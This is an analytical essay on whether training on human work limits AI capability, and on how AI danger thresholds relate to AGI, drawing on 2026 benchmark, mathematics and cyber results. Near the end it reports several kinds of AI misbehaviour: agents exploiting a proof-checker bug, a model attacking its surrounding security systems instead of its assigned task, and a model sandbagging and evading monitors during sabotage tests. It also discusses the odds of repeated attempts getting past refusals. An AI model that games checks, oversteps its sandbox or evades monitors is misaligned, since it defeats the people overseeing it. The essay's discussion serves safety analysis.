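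Even if training on human work creates a real barrier, it might not rule out superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues think the barrier could hold each AI near human level while large groups of AIs still went far beyond that level. If superintelligence requires new concepts, someone has to test them against the physical world, and recursive improvement might then go no faster than laboratory experiments allow.

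### Whether capability needs experience of a world

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao makes a broader argument, using the language model GPT-3 as his example. He thinks it makes sense to call something intelligent only if, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that thing. A baby's confused sensations eventually resolve into a self and a surrounding world because a real world, with distances and solid objects, produces them. Rao thinks text and images scraped from the internet lack this structure and are only a "junk-heap" of recorded sensations, so a model trained on them can at best have something like a dream. He compares talk of a superintelligent GPT to a Douglas Adams joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue.

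Rao makes a partial exception for AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go by playing games in a very limited world whose structure it could discover. He allows that a robot with a body might get further, but he thinks anyone building a "super" AI this way is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

A LessWrong user replied in the comments that Rao seems to accept that AI with robot bodies could do the things people do, such as inventing technology and changing plans when they fail. Somebody might eventually build such an AI, and its owners could then run it a hundred times faster than a brain and make billions of copies. So if Rao is right about text, he has ruled out only one way of building powerful AI.

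He also seems to be wrong about text. People who live in the world wrote it, and their writing preserves much of the world's structure. A model can't predict how recipes, accident reports and physics exercises continue without learning something about heat, speed and weight. In one test, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, at an average cost of under $3 each, according to the Russian-language article *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026). The physicists first marked several of its correct answers as wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. These results would be surprising if the text it learned from were a junk-heap. But the problems only required known methods, so the results are no evidence against the abstraction barrier.

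### Models that have read only old books

Researchers have begun to build models much like the one in the thought experiment. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists four that developers trained from scratch on historical text. Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1910 doesn't work reliably, because information about later events still affects its answers.

One of the largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They want to find out whether such models can arrive at inventions from after their training data ends, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935. They also quote Demis Hassabis, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

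The results so far are much more modest. Levine and colleagues showed models of this kind a few programs in Python, a computer language that appeared six decades after their training data ends, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved far fewer than equally large models trained on web text, though they improved steadily with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the function that decodes it. To do this, it only had to pick the right plus sign and change it to a minus sign.

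It's hard to draw a conclusion about the barrier from this. Talkie has only 13 billion parameters, and a modern model of that size wouldn't discover general relativity either. Scanning errors also damaged the old text. In controlled tests, models trained on uncorrected machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with an otherwise identical model trained on the modern web. Talkie did worse on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

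Modern knowledge also leaks into the training data. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War from some later documents that got past the filter. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with questions about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Any discovery by a historical model would need the same scrutiny, since one modern footnote could contain the answer.

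### Averaging out the teachers' mistakes

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) claims that, because of formal limits, language models will inevitably fail beyond their training data. But to outperform every person it learned from, a model doesn't always need to go beyond what those people collectively know.

Suppose three chess players each find the best move 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they vote between two candidate moves, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

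$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 64.8\%$$

With 101 such players, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A single model trained on many players' games can reproduce this majority vote. It estimates the share of players who would choose each move, and its developers can set it to always play the most popular one.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether chess models could outplay the people whose games they were trained on. They used Lichess games and left out all players above a certain rating. A model trained only on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1500 when it always chose the move it gave the highest probability, and so did a model trained on players rated up to 1300. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the right move matters a great deal.

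A third model learned from players rated up to 1500 and didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, because a vote cancels out errors only if they differ. Averaging can therefore remove the players' individual lapses, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them make, such as falling for the same trap. Averaging the views of physicists in 1911 wouldn't have produced general relativity, because almost all of them believed Newton.

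### Search and self-play

A system can also look further ahead than the people it learned from. AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human Go players. During a game, it used what it had learned to pick out promising moves and searched through the ways the game might continue. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It started with only the rules and played at random. In each position it searched ahead before moving, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the better move and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search better, and this cycle repeated over millions of games. After three days of training,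 AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

The ratings below use a scale on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Human games used in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, to start with | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | None | 5,185 |
| The same AlphaGo Zero, without search | None | 3,055 |

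AlphaGo Master started from human games and still went far beyond any person, winning all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Starting from human games may have made it somewhat weaker, but did not hold it to human level. People often cite AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, as proof that human data holds AI back, and within a day it was beating a similar network trained purely to imitate human players. That network stayed near human level, but unlike Master, it was only trained to imitate people.

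AlphaGo Zero is also some evidence against the abstraction barrier. It discovered standard opening sequences that human players had taken centuries to develop, and later replaced some of them with others. It was slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn in their first lessons. Grandmasters who studied its successor, AlphaZero, found ideas that didn't appear in human games. A defender of the barrier can reply that people supplied the basic concepts of Go (the board, the stones and the rules), but nobody supplies the basic concepts of nature. That distinction is fair, but it narrows the barrier, because much valuable work also takes place within rules that people already know.

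Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could improve in a similar way. A model would use extra computing power to find better answers than its first attempts, and developers would train the next model on those answers. This requires a way to tell which answers are better. When models train repeatedly on their own output without any selection, they stop improving and can get worse.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

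In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check which of a model's answers are correct. In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, developers have the model attempt a problem many times, then adjust it so that whatever it did in the successful attempts becomes more likely. No person has to show the model how to solve the problem, so in principle it can find methods that no person has used.

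In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, varying the number of attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with hundreds, the base models caught up and often overtook them. In one comparison on the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, with 1,024 attempts at each, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 19. The base model solved every problem that the trained model did.

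Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more likely to use reasoning they were already capable of, but narrowed the range of things they tried. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training might raise its success rate on a single attempt from 1% to 90% without enabling it to solve any new problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied that a correct answer doesn't show correct reasoning. The answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. When they counted only attempts with both sound reasoning and a correct answer, the trained model kept its lead even with very many attempts. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues had read some of the untrained models' solutions to hard problems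 and found valid reasoning for most of those problems.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of task. The original model failed some logic puzzles no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model solved them almost every time. Training helped least where the original model was already good, and on some mathematics tests it didn't expand the range of problems the model could solve.

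Reinforcement learning can add abilities, at least in areas where the model starts out weak. The distinction between adding an ability and making an existing one more reliable may also matter less than it seems. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a model finds each with a probability of 10%. It will complete the proof once in ten billion attempts on average. If training raises the probability of each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. The untrained model was arguably already capable of the proof, but it would succeed too rarely for anyone to see it.

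### Unsolved problems in 2026

People have to know the answers to most test problems to mark them, so even GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 doesn't show that AI can go beyond what people have worked out. Solutions to unsolved problems are better evidence. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős, which were posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes nine solutions to Erdős problems reported by researchers at Google DeepMind, including solutions to two problems that had been open for 56 years. The researchers' system combined language models with Lean, which checked the proofs.

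Two out of 68 is a low success rate, but professional mathematicians had left these problems unsolved. A model held to human level might still have solved a few that nobody had tried hard to solve, so the success rate alone is weak evidence about whether training on human work holds AI to that level.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group stands for one problem, the model solved at most about 9% of the problems, since some of the solutions are only partial. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of work with ChatGPT Pro.

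Many of the proofs come with versions in Lean, and these deserve the most confidence, provided that the formal statements mean what they should. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company had published about half of the results without full verification. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 manuscripts are a small share of the 722, but they are only the ones in which OpenAI found problems almost immediately, and outside mathematicians need far longer to read hundreds of papers.

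Some of the papers are also very hard to read. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, one senior mathematician tried to read the manuscript on a problem that had interested him for years and said that, as a journal reviewer, he would have rejected it at once. He was objecting to the writing, and a badly written proof can still be correct.

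### New concepts or faster recombination

If even a fraction of these results are correct and new, AI trained on human work can produce mathematics that no human had produced. Lerchner's hypothesis is compatible with this. Genewein and colleagues ask whether AI's superhuman results come only from speed and memory. A model could solve many open problems by trying thousands of combinations of known techniques, without any new concepts.

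New concepts are hard to distinguish from recombinations of known techniques, because people usually recognise an important concept by what others go on to do with it. When Évariste Galois introduced groups around 1830, his work could have looked like a clever trick for studying equations. Mathematicians needed decades to find out how much else groups could explain. The 2026 results are too recent for that test, and bad writing makes any new ideas in them harder to pick up and use. So far they are better evidence of fast and very thorough recombination than of new concepts. The distinction is partly a matter of degree, since most published human mathematics also combines known techniques.

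Recombining existing ideas could by itself take AI far beyond any individual, because nobody has read all of mathematics, let alone tried each technique on every problem. But it might not be enough to meet DeepMind's definition of superintelligence. Ten thousand experts working together for ten years would presumably form some new concepts, and an AI that couldn't do the same would fall behind them on problems that required new concepts.

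### Where checkable rewards run out

AI has moved furthest from human examples in games, mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answer. Physics is now following, at least for calculations. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, researchers at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 AI answers marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real physics errors. The rest came from faulty questions, reference answers and marking. One of the researchers, John Sous, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult. But he thinks interesting physics begins when people meet something confusing and build a model to explain it, and that it isn't yet clear whether AI can do such research from start to finish.

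A calculation also can't show which theory is true of our universe. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physicists already have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity and lack the experimental evidence to choose between them. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published another framework after extensive work with GPT-6 Astra. Other physicists' responses ranged from technical objections to accusations of a publicity stunt, and no program can determine whether the framework is right.

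Experiments can supply the missing reward, and AI has begun to run some. In one at Yale, Anthropic's Claude controls laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collects the data. In a single night, it does work that would take a person a week. This is a modest form of the contact with the physical world that Lerchner and Rao think AI lacks. The setup works because atoms respond quickly and machines control the whole apparatus. A drug trial gives the same kind of reward, but only after several years, which is far too slow for a system that learns from thousands of attempts.

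Automatic checks can also fail when an AI searches hard enough for a way around them. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to many of the others. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. Checks on a superhuman system would have to withstand superhuman attempts to get around them, and people would no longer have their own solutions to compare with its answers.

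For a condolence letter or an essay, the reward is usually the opinion of human raters, or of an AI that learned to imitate them. The persuasion experiments suggest that a model can become better than any individual at satisfying such judges, but the judges still determine what counts as better, so even superhuman writing is shaped by human preferences. A mathematical proof needn't resemble human work at all, as long as it is valid.

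A single model can be held to human level in some skills and exceed it in others, and this is probably true of today's leading models to some extent. The view that human-level AI leads to superintelligence depends on AI research being one of the skills in which models exceed people. A computer can check much of that work, but not the choice of research question, because it may take years to find out whether a question was a good one. Until someone finds a faster test, AI will have to learn how to choose questions mostly from people, and may not get much better at it than they are.

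## What each view implies about when danger appears

If AI research is the skill that takes AI past human level, the danger begins when AI becomes good at it. People who hold the route view tend to treat AGI as the threshold to watch, and expect little time to respond afterwards. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) thinks AI capability will probably run away once AI systems match human researchers at AI research, and that this has arguably begun. If progress became ten times faster within a year and a half, as the averaged estimates suggest, governments would have to act quickly. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. On this view, safeguards have to be ready before AGI arrives.

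On the module view, the danger comes from the core. A system could design a pathogen without having human social skills. It could arrive years before human-complete AI, and perhaps nobody would ever join the two. It wouldn't need an artificial interface, because a malicious biologist could operate it. A test for human-level generality would miss such a system, so an AI's failure on that test is reassuring only if the AI lacks an ability it would need to cause harm.

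### How much earlier danger could come

AGI requires many abilities, while a particular kind of harm requires only some of them. Suppose AGI requires ten, and AI reaches human level in one more each year, in random order, so that AGI arrives in year 10. If a harm requires three of the ten, at human level, it becomes possible on average in year

$$\frac{3 \times (10 + 1)}{3 + 1} = 8.25$$

This is a year and nine months before AGI, and there is a 70% chance that the harm becomes possible at least a year early. A harm that requires only one ability becomes possible in year 5.5 on average.

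Danger would arrive at the same time as AGI if all of an AI's abilities improved together, as they might in a general model. It could arrive after AGI if the harm requires far more than human skill, as breaking into systems that already withstand human experts might. But an AI can sometimes make up for a weakness with a strength that people lack. Go programs could beat the best players in the world despite a blind spot that amateurs later learned to exploit.

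### Thresholds for particular capabilities

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that we stop using AGI as a threshold. It calls AGI a vague goalpost, because AI could threaten national security while still being unable to fold clothes. It would base policy on three capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development.

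The route view depends on AI becoming able to do research, which could happen before or after AGI. So even someone sure that the route view is right has reason to watch research ability instead of AGI. The two views then differ less on what to measure than on how much warning the measurements will give.

Somebody has to write a list in advance, so a general system could be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to test. The more the system can learn, the more likely this becomes. Generality is still worth measuring because it is a sign that the list may be incomplete.

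### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from combining three properties: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He thinks only humans currently combine all three at a high level. He would hold developers of AI systems that do so liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, and hold executives criminally liable in some cases. Systems that lack one of the properties would get a "safe harbor", where the ordinary rules on fault apply.

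| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High at driving | Existing regulation, no extra liability |
| Limited personal assistant | High | High | Modest | Ordinary liability |
| Expert system that only answers questions | Low | High | High | Ordinary liability |
| Narrow, passive virology expert | Low | Low | High in virology | Probably a stricter regulatory tier |
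| Full AGI | High | High | High | Strict liability, and no development without safety guarantees |

The virology system has only one of the three properties, but Aguirre thinks it should probably face stricter regulation anyway. This seems right, and it means the three properties can't replace a list of dangerous capabilities. They are a better guide to the risk of losing control, since an AI that can't act by itself, or can act only in one domain, is easier to contain. Aguirre also concedes that greatly increasing any one property tends to increase the others.

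He would back up these rules with a limit on the computation behind any AI output, starting at 10^27 operations. This would restrict the giant general models that the route view is about, but it might not restrict a specialised core at all. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing power as GPT-4. The limit would also weaken as algorithms improved. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, developers could do the same work with a tenth of the computing power after two and a half years.

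### Separate services as a safer design

Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead of AGI. Tool AI can include systems made of several parts that people can monitor, none of which would be close to AGI. He credits this modular approach partly to Drexler, who thinks a single powerful agent would be riskier than equally capable services with separate, limited tasks. One service could propose a plan and others could compete to find flaws in it. If the services kept no memory of earlier dealings, they would have little opportunity to collude.

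This design protects better against loss of control than against misuse. A service that only finds security flaws can help a criminal without exceeding its task. Drexler accepts that AI services would bring serious risks of their own, and expects the main threat to be human misuse and recklessness. Commercial pressure to turn tools into agents would also weaken the design.

### Cyber capability in 2026

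The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

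With only ten attempts, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulation was also easier than most real attacks. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

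The results improved within weeks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second one that the earlier version had failed to complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

Long attacks can become feasible suddenly. If an attack had 32 equally hard steps and the model had one try at each, it would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to complete 30% of attacks, and at 98.4% to complete 60%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would double the share of attacks completed. Real models can retry, and some steps are harder than others, but the example shows why a threshold based on completed attacks may give little warning. Counting the steps a model completes gives more warning.

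On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification, the first time the company had applied it to a model. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company planned to restrict the model's strongest cyber capabilities.

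OpenAI's classification of Astra is a company's judgement of its own product, and calling a model dangerously capable can also be good advertising. But OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of the risk, which makes the classification more credible.

Even so, there was no agreement that Astra was an AGI. ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, which its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes as requiring an AI to explore unfamiliar environments, work out how they behave, identify its own goals and plan how to reach them. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announced a score of 99.9%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and that ARC Prize was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling Astra an AGI was still lacking.

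### Which view the cyber evidence supports

The order of events supports the module view's warning. A government that waited for experts to agree that AGI existed would have done nothing about a model whose own developer considered it a critical risk.

A low score on a test of generality would not have been reassuring either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise when GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did badly on the test despite having solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The low score came partly from the test's settings. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense what it had done so far. The low score also gave no indication of what Sol might do in a network. In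 a separate test without the usual safeguards, Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56% of the time instead of solving its assigned cyber task.

But Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra are all general models, so the capability didn't come from a separate core. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. METR's results imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks in general. We would expect such similar rates if cyber capability were mostly a by-product of getting better at software. This is some evidence for the route view's claim that one faculty produces many abilities, but hacking and programming are so similar that we can infer little from it about whether conversation depends on the same faculty.

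Dangerous capability may also have preceded generality by only a short time. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that Astra had essentially reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. By 17 November, eleven weeks after the Critical classification, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. A perfect score on one test doesn't establish AGI, but someone who defines AGI as matching the median human could reasonably argue that Astra had already reached it. The evidence shows that dangerous capability came before agreement about AGI, but not that it came before AGI itself.

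Aguirre's three properties fit the events fairly well, since these models became more dangerous as they learned to carry out long attacks by themselves. But OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't mention generality. A specialised attack system would also qualify, and a government that watched only general models could miss it.

### Whether a human-like interface makes a system safer

An interface that understands people should make some accidents less likely. If someone asks it to free up space on a company's computers, it should realise they don't want the payroll records deleted. Drexler points out that language models have already learned a lot about what people approve of, and that other systems could consult these models before acting. An interface can also refuse harmful requests, and if it reasons in ordinary language, people can check its reasoning for signs of trouble.

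Astra's results give this answer some support. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems in the test where Sol tried 56% of the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

The other answer is that a human-like interface mainly makes people feel safe. Aguirre compares an AI that acts as its users want to an employee who follows orders perfectly without caring about the company. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad behaviour may be like teaching a psychopath to lie better to a parole board. A pleasant manner is easy to produce, and people are used to treating it as a sign of good character. The better an AI gets at dealing with people, the less they can tell from its manner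 what it will do when nobody is checking.

Readable reasoning could become less useful for the same reason. OpenAI found that Astra had more control than Sol over the reasoning it wrote down and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage tasks. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in coded text. But by OpenAI's measures, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even though it behaved better.

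A good interface also lets more people use a dangerous core, since almost anyone can type a request but few can operate specialist attack software. Refusals offset this only in part, because people can keep trying. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including monitoring that can detect repeated abuse.

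Both answers can be right, because they concern different dangers. An interface that understands people makes misunderstandings less likely, but its polite behaviour is weak evidence against deception and no evidence that the core is harmless. If the core is a separate system, the interface's behaviour reveals almost nothing about it, so engineers have to test the core directly. If a single model does both jobs, its behaviour in conversation is some evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, but it may be capable enough to fake good behaviour, so the most useful tests are ones it can't distinguish from ordinary work.
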